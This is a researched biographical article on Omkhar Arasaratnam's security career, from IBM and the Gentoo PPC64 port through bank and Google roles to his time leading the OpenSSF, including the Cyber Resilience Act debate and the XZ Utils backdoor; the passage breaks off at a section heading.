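# The career of Omkhar Arasaratnam, from enterprise security to the Open Source Security Foundation and LinkedIn

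## Who is Omkhar Arasaratnam, and what did he do before 2023?

Omkhar Arasaratnam is a Canadian-American security engineer and executive. He spent fourteen years at IBM, eight years at four banks and about three years at Google before he became General Manager of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) on 1 May 2023. He left in September 2024 and joined LinkedIn as a distinguished engineer, a senior technical rank that usually does not involve managing a team.

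Open source software has code that anyone may read, use, change and share under its licence. Every project depends on maintainers, who review changes and decide what to release. Companies and governments build their own systems from these projects. The components, tools and people involved in building and delivering a piece of software make up its software supply chain, and a flaw in one popular component can spread through that chain into thousands of products. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open source projects, also hosts the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), where companies from across the industry work to improve the security of open source software.

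Arasaratnam himself is the source for most of the dates, duties and budgets in his career. The fullest account is a third-party copy of his LinkedIn profile, *Omkhar Arasaratnam*, which covers his jobs since 1998. The copy omits his employer's name for 2012 to 2014 and describes the wrong companies in its entries for Deutsche Bank and JPMorgan Chase. Shorter biographies fill those gaps but add almost nothing about his work.

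### IBM, 1998–2012

Arasaratnam held eight posts at IBM, according to his profile.

| Years | Title | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | US Mobiles Technical Support | Second-level and supervisory support in a call centre |
| 2002–2003 | Windows and Linux System Administrator | Servers for IBM and its Canadian outsourcing customers |
| 2004 | Team Lead, Intel Server Services | Linux architecture, patching, server consolidation |
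| 2004–2007 | Security & Privacy Architect | Security programmes, penetration testing and forensics for clients |
| 2007–2009 | Lead Enterprise Architect, Component Infrastructure Roadmap | Infrastructure planning for large US companies |
| 2009–2011 | Lead Senior IT Security Architect | Design and sale of security services in Canada |
| 2011–2012 | Global Chief Security Architect, SmartCloud Enterprise+ | Security of a managed cloud service |
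| 2012 | Industry Architect, Pensions | IBM technology for pension administration and investment |

He described the start as "very humble beginnings" on OpenSSF's podcast, *What's in the SOSS?* (2024). In the administrator's job, he began working with Linux daily. He kept more than 30 Linux servers in line with IBM's internal security rules, helped organise vulnerability scans, and wrote an automated installation method that, by his count, halved the time to build a server. As a team lead in 2004, he ran a study of automatic patching tools, which he credits with cutting his unit's security workload by 60%.

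Security became his main occupation later that year. He acted as chief information security officer for government and financial clients, and in 2005 and 2006 he led a team of penetration testers, who attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. He says the team brought in over $1 million in revenue across Canada and the Caribbean. He also worked on security policies and on compliance with Sarbanes-Oxley and Bill 198, the American and Ontario laws on financial reporting.

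From 2007, Arasaratnam lists larger projects, starting with a $20 million data-centre project for a US retailer. He then lists contracts he worked on as a security architect with profit-and-loss responsibility in Canada, worth $19 million with the Government of Alberta and $30 million for an effort called Project Phoenix. His last large job at IBM was SmartCloud Enterprise+, a service in which IBM ran computing infrastructure for its customers. He led the security design and was responsible for compliance with outside rules, including those for payment cards and American health records. He had to show outside authorities that machines under IBM's control met their rules, a problem he would face again at Google on a much larger scale.

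### Gentoo and the Linux kernel

When the Linux Foundation introduced Arasaratnam in 2023, it wrote that he "began his career" as a PPC64 maintainer for Gentoo and a contributor to the Linux kernel. According to dated records, he did this work between 2003 and 2006, by which time he had been at IBM for at least five years.

Gentoo is a Linux distribution, an operating system built around the Linux kernel, and its users typically compile programs from source code on their own machines. PPC64 is the 64-bit branch of the PowerPC processor family. Programmers had written much of the available software for Intel PCs, so packages often failed to compile on other processors until someone fixed them one by one. In May 2004, Tom Gall's *Announce gentoo/ppc64 beta* offered a test version of Gentoo for Apple's Power Macintosh G5 and several lines of IBM server. Gall was an IBM employee and former PPC64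 kernel maintainer, as pvdabeel noted in *Gentoo/PPC64 Beta Live CDs Released*.

Within two weeks, Arasaratnam filed *Include ppc64-utils in PPC Live CD* (2004), a request on Gentoo's bug tracker for the project to add IBM's tools for updating firmware on these machines. The request took more than a year, partly because a Gentoo developer asked IBM for the source code and got no reply. Gall also proposed Arasaratnam as a developer, writing in the recruitment record under the handle tgall (2004) that he had done a lot with Gentoo and that they worked for the same company. A recruiter closed the application after Arasaratnam failed to send in the entrance quizzes. Arasaratnam apologised, saying his "Real Job" had been hectic.

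He kept sending fixes in the meantime. In March 2005 he submitted a patch to make *xfsprogs* (2005), the tools for the XFS file system, compile on PPC64. Another developer traced the problem to an outdated setting and removed the code responsible the same day. A week later he posted a patch for *sysklogd* (2005), the program that records system messages, which would not compile on PPC64. The patch was based on Red Hat's version and also fixed some "off by one" buffer overflows, errors in which a program writes just past the end of its allotted memory. Gentoo never adopted it, but while reworking it Gall found that a kernel header file for PPC64 was faulty and wrote a correction.

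On 2 May 2005, the recruiter Tom Martin (slarti) announced in *New Developer* (2005) that Arasaratnam had access to Gentoo's systems and would help with the PPC64 port. Later that month, Plate called him a "Gentoo PPC64 developer" in *Gentoo Weekly Newsletter 30 May 2005* and invited users to meet him at the Ottawa Linux Symposium. His formal role had ended by September 2006, when a colleague closed the sysklogd request, partly because Arasaratnam had retired from the project.

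There is less evidence of his work on the kernel. On 15 December 2003, the developer Martin Bligh posted a list of the changes in his own experimental version of the kernel (LKML 2003). He credited "Paul Mackerras / Omkhar" with a patch to "Allow protocol 254". The surname is missing, but it is fairly safe to assume this is Arasaratnam, because the first name is rare and Mackerras was a leading PowerPC developer. Bligh's version was separate from the official kernel, and his message doesn't indicate that the patch had been added to the official one.

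A bug report from March 2005 also shows how Arasaratnam worked. In *sym53c8xx Broken on pp64* (2005), he told the kernel developers that version 2.6.11 could no longer start the disk adapter in an IBM p630 server. The driver wrongly detected a misconfigured cache and stopped. The adapter worked under version 2.6.9 and under AIX, IBM's own Unix. Linus Torvalds (2005), the creator of Linux, replied in under two hours and asked him to try the versions in between. Later that month, Arasaratnam reported from an IBM Canada address that 2.6.10 also worked, and that copying its driver into the newer kernel did not fix the fault. This suggested that the cause was a change elsewhere in the kernel.

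His work on the Gentoo port was most likely a side interest that suited IBM, his employer, which wanted Linux to run well on its processors. He told OpenSSF in 2024 that he had maintained the port "as part of my duties at IBM", and the IBM hardware, address and mentor all fit that account. But he also spoke of having time on his hands, his profile does not list Gentoo among the duties of any post, and Martin's announcement gives his occupation as security consultant.

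### Three banks, 2012–2018

Arasaratnam left IBM in 2012 to become Chief Security Architect at a bank. The copied profile does not name the bank, but the Linux Foundation lists TD Bank Group between IBM and Deutsche Bank among his employers, and The Org's *Omkhar Arasaratnam*, an entry in a directory of company staff, also lists TD. His team wrote a reference architecture, a set of standard security designs that project teams could adopt instead of creating their own each time. He also advised on payment-card rules, fraud analytics, a mobile wallet and systems to prevent leaks of confidential data.

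From 2014 to 2016, he was CTO of CISO and Global Head of CISO Cyber Security Strategy, Architecture and Engineering at Deutsche Bank, which made him the chief technologist in the chief information security officer's department. He rebuilt the security architecture team and re-established a Security Architecture Board in the "second line of defence". In banks that use this model, business and technology units own their risks, a separate group of risk and compliance staff checks them, and internal auditors check both. The board therefore had a duty to challenge projects it did not run. From May 2015, he also led security engineering on an interim basis.

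Credit Suisse made him Global Head of Cyber Security and regional head of Technology Security Services for the Americas in 2016. He says he had a team of 40 in New York, Raleigh and Zurich, an operating budget of 25 million Swiss francs and a yearly project portfolio of 10 million. Much of the job was dealing with regulators. When US bank regulators find a problem, they issue a "Matter Requiring Attention", or a "Matter Requiring Immediate Attention" if it is urgent, and the bank must show that it has corrected the problem. Arasaratnam writes that he led the resolution of "numerous" such findings. He also introduced a planning model that directed project money to the largest security risks first.

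### JPMorgan Chase: Data Trust and the keys, 2018–2020

His main technical work in banking was on Data Trust, which his profile describes as JPMorgan's in-house "next generation data protection technology". He set its technical direction and built the group that ran it, which had more than 100 engineers in the United States, Argentina, Singapore and India and a budget of $30 million a year. The group also ran the bank's cryptographic infrastructure.

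A data-protection system protects the information itself, whereas ordinary security controls protect the network, server or login page around it. The data is encrypted, so a thief who copies a database gets only scrambled values. Anyone who holds the key can read the data, however, so the keys also need protection. Large organisations usually encrypt each record with a data key, then encrypt that key with a master key. The master key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that performs the calculation internally and does not release the key. A key management system controls which applications may request which keys, replaces keys on a schedule and withdraws them after a breach. Arasaratnam lists both hardware security modules and key management systems among his responsibilities.

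The one application he cites is the online service through which customers dispute a credit-card charge. The program has to show a customer the right transaction, and perhaps pass details to a merchant or an investigator, while keeping the card number unreadable to everyone else who touches the file. A central service can enforce that rule in the same way for every program that uses it, so each development team doesn't have to write its own encryption and risk getting it wrong. He says the system protected the data of over 150 million card customers. His description doesn't make clear how Data Trust divided the work between encryption and other techniques. He does mention shared "rulesets and protection schemas", which he promoted to other financial firms through two industry security groups, and this suggests that the system applied written rules to each category of data. He also drew up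 joint plans with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, because the bank was preparing to move some of its computing into their clouds and its data would need the same protection there.

All of these figures come from Arasaratnam himself. His profile lists his title as "Director of Data Management and Protection Technology", but Data443 (2020), a data-security company that appointed him to its advisory board, called him a former "Executive Director of Data Project Engineering". Executive director is a grade at JPMorgan, so one title may describe his rank and the other his function.

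### Google: the regulated cloud, 2020–2023

Google hired him from one of the kinds of customer it most wanted to win. A cloud provider saves money by having many customers share the same machines. Their data may be stored in several countries, and engineers anywhere may be on call to repair a fault. Some customers cannot legally accept those terms. An American arms manufacturer must keep certain technical data away from foreign nationals, even if they work for its cloud provider. A European ministry may worry that a US court could order an American company to hand over the ministry's files. The industry calls services that meet such demands "regulated cloud."

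One solution is to build a separate data centre for each class of customer, which is expensive and tends to leave those customers with older and fewer products. Google's Assured Workloads instead uses software to impose the restrictions on the ordinary cloud. The customer chooses a set of rules, such as those for US federal agencies, and puts its projects in a folder where those rules apply. The system then limits where the data can be stored, which products the customer can turn on, how encryption keys work and which Google staff can give support. It also flags later changes that break the rules.

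Engineers have to make each product, whether a database or a machine-learning service, comply with the limits before Google can offer it to such customers. Arasaratnam writes in his profile that his organisation of about 100 software engineers and some 200 others in the United States, the EU and India brought more than 150 Assured Workloads products to general release.

He says he was the sole technical contact in negotiations with the authorities. The US negotiations covered FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the federal scheme for approving unclassified cloud services, and the Defense Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5, for sensitive but unclassified military information. He also lists Italian and Saudi requirements. For European customers, his group developed Sovereign Controls by Partners, which gives a local company some of the control Google would otherwise hold, such as custody of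 encryption keys. The first partners were T-Systems in Germany and S3NS, a French company that Thales set up with Google.

The commercial figures in the profile are for potential customer spending, not revenue. He credits the Assured Workloads releases with "unlocking" more than $200 billion in total addressable market, which is an estimate of what every possible customer might spend with any supplier. The $280 million he gives for the European partnerships is a sales pipeline, meaning deals under discussion.

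Sources give three versions of his Google title. The profile lists "Director of Engineering, Regulated Cloud Solutions", and SC Media's *Omkhar Arasaratnam*, a speaker biography from his OpenSSF period, uses nearly the same wording. Data443 wrote "Director of Engineering, Assurant Security" in July 2020. "Assurant" looks like an error for "Assurance", or he may have joined under one title and left under another.

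### Patents, publications and standards

Biographies of Arasaratnam often credit him with "several granted patents". At least three US patents list him as an inventor, under the fuller first name Omkharan: 8,615,789 on weighing assertions of trust, 8,396,842 on checking data outside the program that uses it, and 9,229,711 on keeping a pool of virtual machines ready for sudden demand. A later international application, WO2024118389, titled "Software defined community cloud", is close in subject to his work at Google, but it is a request for protection and not a granted patent.

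His publications are few and mostly practical. While at IBM, he wrote the opening chapter of *Auditing Cloud Computing*, a 2011 handbook edited by Ben Halpert. He also co-wrote "Privacy Requirements and Realities of Digital Public Goods", a paper at the 2024 USENIX symposium on usable privacy and security. The paper won a social-impact prize in a New York University research competition.

The claim that he "led contributions to many international standards" also refers to his work at IBM. According to his profile, in 2011 and 2012 he was the company's global lead for contributions to two committees of the standards bodies ISO and IEC, one on cloud computing and one on security. The security work included the 2013 revision of ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known standard for managing information security. Leading one company's contributions is a narrower role than leading the standard, and it is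 hard to verify from the finished documents because ISO does not name contributors in them.

### "More than 25 years"

In May 2023 the Linux Foundation described its new appointee, Arasaratnam, as an executive with "more than 25 years of experience leading global organizations". This overstates his leadership experience, because he only started his working life in 1998, at IBM's call centre, and spent four years in telephone support.

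Arasaratnam was more careful in the interview on the same page, where he said he had 20 years in security and used 25 only for his interest in open source. Twenty is about right if the vulnerability scans and security rules he handled as an administrator count, but a year or so too high if the count starts with his first security title in 2004. SC Media describes "over 20 years" of leading global cybersecurity projects, which uses the lower number but treats all of that time as leadership.

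He also recalled being "adamant" early in his career about remaining an individual contributor, an employee who does technical work without managing a team. A manager who had also started as an engineer changed his mind by comparing leading people to designing distributed systems, in which parts must be able to fail safely. He first became a team lead in 2004 and first held a post with "global" in its title in 2011, twelve years before OpenSSF hired him.

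## Why did OpenSSF appoint him, and how did he run it?

OpenSSF (2023) announced Arasaratnam's appointment on 10 May 2023, the day of its conference in Vancouver and nine days after he started work. He replaced Brian Behlendorf, who had led the foundation through what Governing Board chair Jamie Thomas (2023) called its "formative years". Behlendorf became Chief Technology Officer and said he looked forward to spending more time on technical, community and policy problems.

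OpenSSF listed Arasaratnam's former employers and his early work on Linux but did not say specifically why it chose him. Thomas wrote that Arasaratnam had stepped up "to take this initiative to the next level". His years in large companies were probably a big part of the appeal. Each company in OpenSSF's top membership tier appoints someone to the board, and by the end of 2023 the board included people from Google, JPMorgan Chase and IBM, all companies where he had worked.

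The announcement also covered four new members (Hitachi, Lockheed Martin, Salesforce and SAP) and $5 million for Alpha-Omega, an associated project that pays for security work on critical open source software. Microsoft and Google each gave half. OpenSSF did not credit Arasaratnam with this money, and he is unlikely to have raised it in nine days. Alpha-Omega also has its own backers. OpenSSF's *Alpha-Omega 2023 Annual Report* (2024) calls it a "Directed Fund" with three stakeholders: Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

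### The first-month plan

Arasaratnam told the Linux Foundation he had wanted a role that fitted his "personal ethos to make the world more secure". The OpenSSF role combined his interest in open source with his career in security. He spent most of his first 30 days listening to the foundation's stakeholders and intended to turn their feedback into a medium- and long-term plan.

He expected to have to leave some problems unfixed, because a security team never has enough time, money or people for all of them. He constantly worried that one of those decisions would lead to "the next Log4Shell". Log4Shell, which became public in 2021, was a flaw in a logging component that a huge number of Java programs use. It let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text.

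He wanted to set priorities by starting from use cases, which describe who uses a piece of software and what for, and threat models, which describe who might attack it and how. A public repository of software packages, for example, faces thieves who steal maintainers' passwords and strangers who upload malware under names very close to those of popular packages. Better login security helps only against the password theft, so a general aim to "secure the repository" gives little idea of what to do first.

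He then wanted to check those choices with metrics and retrospectives, which are reviews of completed work. Reviewers had to consider what changing direction would require and guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only evidence that supports an earlier decision.

Arasaratnam wanted to prevent security flaws by making programming languages, build systems and frameworks secure by default, so that developers would find it very hard to do something insecure. But OpenSSF doesn't control the major languages or frameworks. It can write guides, build tools, pay for work and try to persuade people, and its General Manager can do only some of that on his own authority.

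### What a General Manager can decide

*The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023), as amended that November, does not mention a General Manager. Under the charter, the Governing Board manages OpenSSF, approves its annual budget and sets its policies. Each representative has one vote, and decisions normally need a simple majority. Linux Foundation staff may attend board meetings but not vote. The Linux Foundation holds OpenSSF's money and has the final say over its use.

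The Technical Advisory Council (TAC) oversees the technical work. Contributors elect six of its nine members, and the board appoints the other three. The council decides which technical initiatives to accept and recommends which ones to fund. In its *organizational structure overview*, OpenSSF divides these initiatives into working groups, which mostly write guides and specifications; projects, which produce software or specifications; and special interest groups, which take on narrower tasks. Each has its own charter, and many participants work for member companies.

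Arasaratnam therefore couldn't set the budget or tell an initiative what to build. He led a small staff, made proposals to the board and the TAC, and spent money within limits others set. In April 2024, for example, he opened a discussion on OpenSSF's public list of TAC business about how staff support should match an initiative's stage of development.

### Technical initiative funding

When he left, Arasaratnam told OpenSSF that the achievement he was proudest of, outside its internal running, was technical initiative funding. OpenSSF had paid for individual pieces of work before, including improvements to a Python tool for handling lists of software components. The new process gave every initiative a regular chance to ask for money. OpenSSF (2024) launched it in March 2024, and the *TI Funding Request Process* sets out the steps:

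1. An initiative applies through a public form on GitHub, giving the problem, the likely cost, the milestones and the people responsible. To qualify, it must be active and the TAC must already have accepted it at one of three stages: sandbox, incubating or graduated.
2. The TAC judges the technical merit of each request in open discussion and then votes. In 2024 it had about a week per round.
3. The General Manager, or a delegate, decides which of the approved requests OpenSSF can afford. Sums above his authority go to the Budget and Finance Committee, the board or both.
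4. Linux Foundation staff arrange the spending, which can take four to eight weeks. For work with several milestones, they may release the money in stages.

OpenSSF tried to fund as many requests as possible in each quarterly round and considered anything above $100,000 separately. If a request had merit but there was no money for it, OpenSSF would publish it and offer it to other funders, such as Alpha-Omega. At the third step, Arasaratnam could turn down a request that the TAC had approved, but he could not fund one that the TAC had rejected.

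On 5 March 2024, while OpenSSF was still working out the rules, the TAC approved two early requests for GUAC, a tool that shows how software components depend on each other. One was for cloud computing credits for a trial version (OpenSSF, *GUAC PoC cloud credits*, 2024). The other, which Mendoza (2024) made in *DEI WG Proposal*, was for an intern. The intern then had to wait for a contract between the Linux Foundation and Outreachy, the internship programme, and a later comment suggests that they missed the spring intake. In April, initiatives asked for stickers, cloud servers for testing, and contractors to work on security tools.

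Arasaratnam argued publicly for one funding request himself. In *S2C2F PAS Submission Funding Request*, the GitHub user camaleon2016 (2024) asked in May 2024 for $4,000 to hire an editor to prepare S2C2F, a framework for using open source components safely, for submission to the standards body ISO. A TAC member asked Arasaratnam to write down the case he had made at a meeting. He replied that many companies may follow a specification that has no official status, but that ISO recognition would make it easier for regulators to use S2C2F under laws such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and would let companies selling to governments declare that they complied with it. His example of an official standard was ISO/IEC 27001:2013, which covers information security.

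Arasaratnam and several TAC members supported the $4,000 request, but Marcela Melara was undecided and voted to defer it. The applicants then withdrew the request, and the TAC closed it in October.

In September 2024, kairoaraujo asked for an outside security audit of RSTUF, a tool that protects package repositories from tampering (*RSTUF Security Audit for 1.0.0*, 2024). The developers were about to release version 1.0 but didn't know what an audit would cost. The TAC tentatively approved the request on 17 September, pending a quote.

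It is hard to say how much money the process distributed under Arasaratnam, because OpenSSF's summary of 2024 in numbers has no total for it. The 25 grants worth $5 million in that summary came from Alpha-Omega. The first clear figure is from the year after he left. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists $663,248 for 14 technical initiatives, or about $47,000 each. Alpha-Omega's average grant in 2023 was more than seven times as large.

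The process also had fewer applicants than its designers wanted. Members reviewed the first year in *2025 Funding Process Iteration* (2024), a discussion opened by Zach Steindler, the TAC's acting chair. Michael Lieberman thought the TAC received so few requests that it could consider them as they arrived. Bob Callaway wanted to keep fixed rounds because they forced the TAC to compare proposals, but he agreed that there was a "lack of requestors" and suspected that many initiatives didn't know about the money. Steindler found a one-week review too short. OpenSSF kept the basic design. According to its later *Technical Initiative Funding* page, the TAC still approves requests, the General Manager still gives final approval, and the reviews are bi-monthly.

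### "Boring" board meetings

Inside the foundation, Arasaratnam's goal was "to make board meetings boring", and he said his last one, in August 2024, "seemed pretty boring to me". By "boring" he meant that board members should trust the staff and know what to expect from them. That required regular meetings, consistent procedures and enough confidence that someone who missed a discussion would still believe "the right thing was being done".

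This was hard with so many companies involved. He tried to work out what each person would consider a win and what worried them most, knowing that one person's win might be another's loss. When he couldn't satisfy everyone, he relied on an open decision process so that the losing side would not suspect "a sleight of hand". He admitted that he hadn't done this perfectly.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because OpenSSF's board normally meets in private. Arun Gupta, then the board's chair, wrote in OpenSSF's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) that the partnership with staff and fellow board members had been strong. This fits Arasaratnam's account, but Gupta didn't name him, and a chair is unlikely to complain about the staff in an annual report.

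### Goals and results

In his first month, Arasaratnam said he wanted OpenSSF to move faster through transparent decisions, accountability, clearer priorities and more participation from around the world. The annual reports for 2023 and 2024 show growth on most of the measures that appear in both.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF members | 106 | 126 |
| People on the TAC | 7 | 9 |
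| Enrolments in the main secure-development course | 6,658 | 8,415 by 27 November |
| Projects signing software with Sigstore | over 22,000 | 62,618 |
| Alpha-Omega grants | 10, over $2.8 million | 25, over $5 million |

The increase in membership is the result most closely tied to his own job, since staff do most of the work of recruiting and keeping members. The 2023 figure is the sum of the regional counts in his letter for that year's report, also available in Japanese as *2023 アニュアル レポート* (2023): 77 members in North America, 15 in Asia, 13 in Europe and one in the Middle East. OpenSSF wanted 20% more European members in 2024 and got 82% of the way to that target. A year later it had 117 members in total, so some of the growth did not last.

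Arasaratnam deserves some of the credit for technical initiative funding. OpenSSF wrote at the launch that the TAC and the board had "defined a process". Arasaratnam, Gupta and Christopher Robinson, who chaired the TAC at the time, all described the funding as a joint achievement, and Arasaratnam thanked Robinson for his part. The funding is also the best match for Arasaratnam's promise of transparent decisions, because anyone can read the requests and the TAC's comments on them.

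His other ideas are harder to trace. In 2023 the Best Practices working group took on a project to write threat models and standard descriptions of typical users for the whole foundation, which is very close to the method he had described. OpenSSF also cut its strategy from five areas to three between the two reports. Both changes fit his plan, but the reports attribute neither to him.

Other people produced most of the technical results. Sigstore, which lets developers sign a release so that users can check where it came from, is a good example of the secure defaults he wanted. Homebrew, a popular package manager, now signs its packages this way and can check them during installation. Sigstore's engineers and the package managers' developers built this, and Alpha-Omega paid for the Homebrew work. SLSA 1.0, a framework for protecting software from tampering during the build, appears among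 the highlights of 2023, but OpenSSF released it in April, before Arasaratnam arrived.

OpenSSF used metrics, as he had promised. For 2024 it set targets of 20% more course enrolments and 10% more general member companies, and it beat both. However, a developer who enrols in a course may never finish it or write safer code afterwards. OpenSSF also couldn't use these figures to judge whether it had chosen the right problems to work on, which is what he had wanted metrics for.

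## What did he do and argue in public as General Manager?

When he left, Arasaratnam told OpenSSF that he had spent much of his time explaining technical matters to non-technical people, and non-technical matters to engineers. Many of those people worked for governments, which were starting to treat open source software as part of their critical infrastructure.

### Washington and the United Nations

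In August 2023 he told the trade publication Nextgov/FCW that the White House's new cyber workforce strategy would help with staff shortages because it focused on education and finding people jobs. His first large government event was the Secure Open Source Software Summit, which OpenSSF hosted in Washington on 12 and 13 September, according to its *Secure Open Source Software Vision Brief 2023* (2023). *Omkhar Arasaratnam*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry, puts attendance at about 90 officials and executives. They came from nine federal bodies, including the National Security Council and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and from 23 companies.

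The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Gathers US Government and Industry Leaders at Secure Open Source Software Summit 2023* (2023) lists three aims for the following year: teaching security to the people who write and use open source software, securing the repositories that distribute it, and helping different industries respond to an incident together. Participants also wanted more tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a simulated attack. The federal agencies responsible for sectors such as energy and finance expressed support for partnering with OpenSSF. The agenda was not binding, and the announcement mentions no new funding.

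In his statement for the summit, Arasaratnam called open source security "a shared duty" of the community, companies, consumers and government. But the community had few representatives there. The only open source foundations on the list of participants were the Linux Foundation and two that it hosts, OpenSSF and the financial industry's FINOS.

The summit also discussed whether AI could help secure open source code. One example was the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, for systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. OpenSSF advised the organisers, but it is unclear how much Arasaratnam did. Team Atlanta, led from Georgia Tech, won the final in August 2025, almost a year after he left.

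On 9 and 10 July 2024, Arasaratnam attended the OSPOs for Good conference at the United Nations headquarters in New York. An OSPO, or open source programme office, is the team that manages how a company, university or government uses and contributes to open source software. Judging by the subtitle of the conference report, *OSPOs for Good* (Muto, Sandberg and colleagues, 2025), the organisers wanted more international work on open source to help meet the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which cover poverty, health, education and the environment. Arasaratnam spoke about how open source contributors could support those goals.

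He was also due to lead a session on "Engaging the Open Source Community" with OpenSSF's chair, Arun Gupta, according to OpenSSF's *Arun Gupta and Giving Back to Security Communities*. OpenSSF put both men on the programme of a related workshop on protecting the software supply chain and making open source sustainable.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed binding rules in the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which would make manufacturers responsible for the security of hardware and software they sell in the EU. They would have to assess a product's risks, document how it met the requirements and fix its vulnerabilities for five years. GitHub's *No cyber resilience without open source sustainability* (2023) put the maximum fine at €15 million or 2.5% of global revenue.

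The draft exempted open source software developed outside a commercial activity. But the Commission counted charging for technical support as a possible sign of commercial activity, and maintainers asked what would happen if they helped a user fix a problem and the user then sent them money. They might have had to meet the same requirements as a manufacturer. Foundations were also unsure whether they were exempt, since they often raise money from companies that use their software.

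Arasaratnam objected to the draft at the Linux Foundation's Open Source Summit Europe, in an interview that The Stack, a technology news site, published in October 2023. He said OpenSSF recognised the law's "good intentions" but found it flawed because it did not account for how individual contributors and foundations support open source. He worried most that fear of liability would discourage both from taking part. He praised the US government for asking the public for information about open source security and memory safety (which concerns errors in how programs use memory) and urged the EU to seek similar input.

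The comparison was reasonable as a point about consultation, but a request for information places no duties on anyone, so it was always going to be more popular than a law with fines. Some people The Stack interviewed were more relaxed about the CRA. Arpit Joshipura, who ran the Linux Foundation's energy projects, thought the press was being dramatic and that both sides wanted secure software. John Smith of the security company Veracode supported the law because a single vulnerability could affect thousands of companies.

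Arasaratnam returned to the dispute in his farewell interview with OpenSSF. He recalled that when Commission executives were asked why they had not consulted the community, they answered that "we asked and nobody turned up". He was probably referring to a panel in February 2023, three months before he joined OpenSSF, at FOSDEM, a large developers' conference in Brussels. The Open Source Initiative's *Why the European Commission must consult the Open Source communities* reports that officials there gave a similar answer, saying it was up to the community to find out about their work and respond to published consultations.

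The officials' actual reply was less curt than either version. They said anyone could have responded to the three-month public consultation, but accepted that large companies had more resources to follow such consultations. One also said it was hard to know whose opinion to treat as the community's, because it had no single representative.

The Open Source Initiative had a good answer to the first point. When the Commission struggled to get responses from small and medium-sized businesses, it sought them out, but it made no equivalent effort to reach open source charities or foundations such as Apache, Eclipse and Python. Arasaratnam blamed both sides. He wanted them to "meet in the middle", and thought that by September 2024 they had begun to do so.

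The EU adopted the final law in October 2024, a month after he left. It does not apply to people who contribute code to open source projects for which they are not responsible, and it still leaves out software that nobody supplies commercially. It creates a category, the "open-source software steward", for organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to projects intended for commercial use. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and, if it is involved in development, report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Authorities cannot fine stewards for breaking these rules. Manufacturers must check the open source components they put in their products and tell the maintainers about any vulnerabilities they find.

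This largely met the objection Arasaratnam had raised, although foundations still faced some regulation. It is hard to say how much he personally contributed. He credited "a lot of hard work" by OpenSSF and other foundations, and the Open Source Initiative and GitHub had published their criticisms before his October interview.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

He reached a much larger audience in spring 2024, after someone sabotaged XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools found in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, unpaid and mostly alone. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Russ Cox, a programmer at Google, reconstructed the attack from mailing lists and code records.

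In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch, followed by several useful ones. From April 2022, other strangers calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to bring in a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Cox thinks the complaints probably came from fake identities created to get Tan more control. By the end of 2022, Tan could add code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a release for the first time.

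In February 2024, Tan hid the code for the backdoor, a secret way into a system, in files that looked like samples for testing the compression tools. Reviewers had little reason to inspect these files. Version 5.6.0 came out on 24 February with an altered build script that was missing from the project's public repository. When Debian or Fedora built its own package from that release, the script inserted the hidden code into an XZ library. On those systems, the SSH server, which lets administrators log in from another computer, loaded this library indirectly. The attacker could then send a hidden command at the start of a connection and run it on the machine without logging in.

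Tan asked Fedora to adopt the new version, and another apparently fake user asked Debian. They may have been in a hurry, because the developers of another Linux component were about to remove the link between the SSH server and the XZ library.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor while running performance tests. He noticed that SSH logins were slow and used too much processing power, and he remembered an odd error in some earlier database tests. He traced the problem to XZ, privately warned Debian and other distributions on 28 March, and told the public the next day. By then, the compromised versions had reached mainly experimental and test releases of Linux.

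Arasaratnam and three colleagues responded on 30 March in *xz Backdoor CVE-2024-3094* (Arasaratnam, Pursell and colleagues, 2024). They told users to return to an older version and attributed the backdoor's quick discovery to the open nature of the software and the community's "diligence and oversight". They also credited Linux distributions for trying new packages in experimental releases before adding them to stable ones.

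They were right that staged releases kept the backdoor off most servers. The claim about openness is weaker. Public code and mailing lists helped Freund and others work out what had happened, but nobody found the backdoor by reviewing the code. Freund said the discovery had depended on "a lot of coincidences", and it came almost five weeks after the first compromised release.

Arasaratnam was more sombre with reporters. "This is not kindergarten stuff," he said in Reuters' *Why a near-miss cyberattack put US officials and the tech industry on edge* (2024). He said it was "incredibly intimidating" for volunteers used to little pay or recognition to learn that well-resourced spies were now hunting them. Many experts suspected an intelligence service because the attacker had been so patient, though Reuters could not establish who Tan was. Arasaratnam also discussed the risks of volunteer-run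 infrastructure with The Economist that April, according to his Wikipedia entry.

Arasaratnam told Cybersecurity Dive that Tan had made small changes over time "just to see if people were watching". The best-known example is a 2021 patch that replaced some code with a less safe version, but that patch was to a different project, libarchive. Tan's early patches to XZ itself look fine to Cox even in retrospect, so they probably served more to build trust than to test whether Collin was paying attention.

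His main argument, in CyberScoop's *Supply chain attack sends shockwaves through open-source community*, was that the attack was "a people problem" because somebody had tricked a human, not because the computer had broken. He did not expect a "silver bullet" against government attacks of this kind, and said the community had yet to agree on what to do about a trusted maintainer who turns out to be malicious. In TechTarget's *XZ backdoor discovery reveals Linux supply chain attack*, he said no perfect set of tools or practices would have prevented the attack, but he hoped a combination of technologies and processes might one day do better.

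Part of the problem was technical, though. The attack relied on a release containing a script that was not in the public repository, and on 28 March Arch Linux switched to building XZ from the repository instead. Arasaratnam said of fixes like this that a malicious maintainer would "find a different way" to exploit people's trust. That is plausible, since a maintainer can also put harmful code in the repository, but more people could see it there, which would make the attack harder. He gave a conference talk on the case in October 2024.

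### The warning to JavaScript projects

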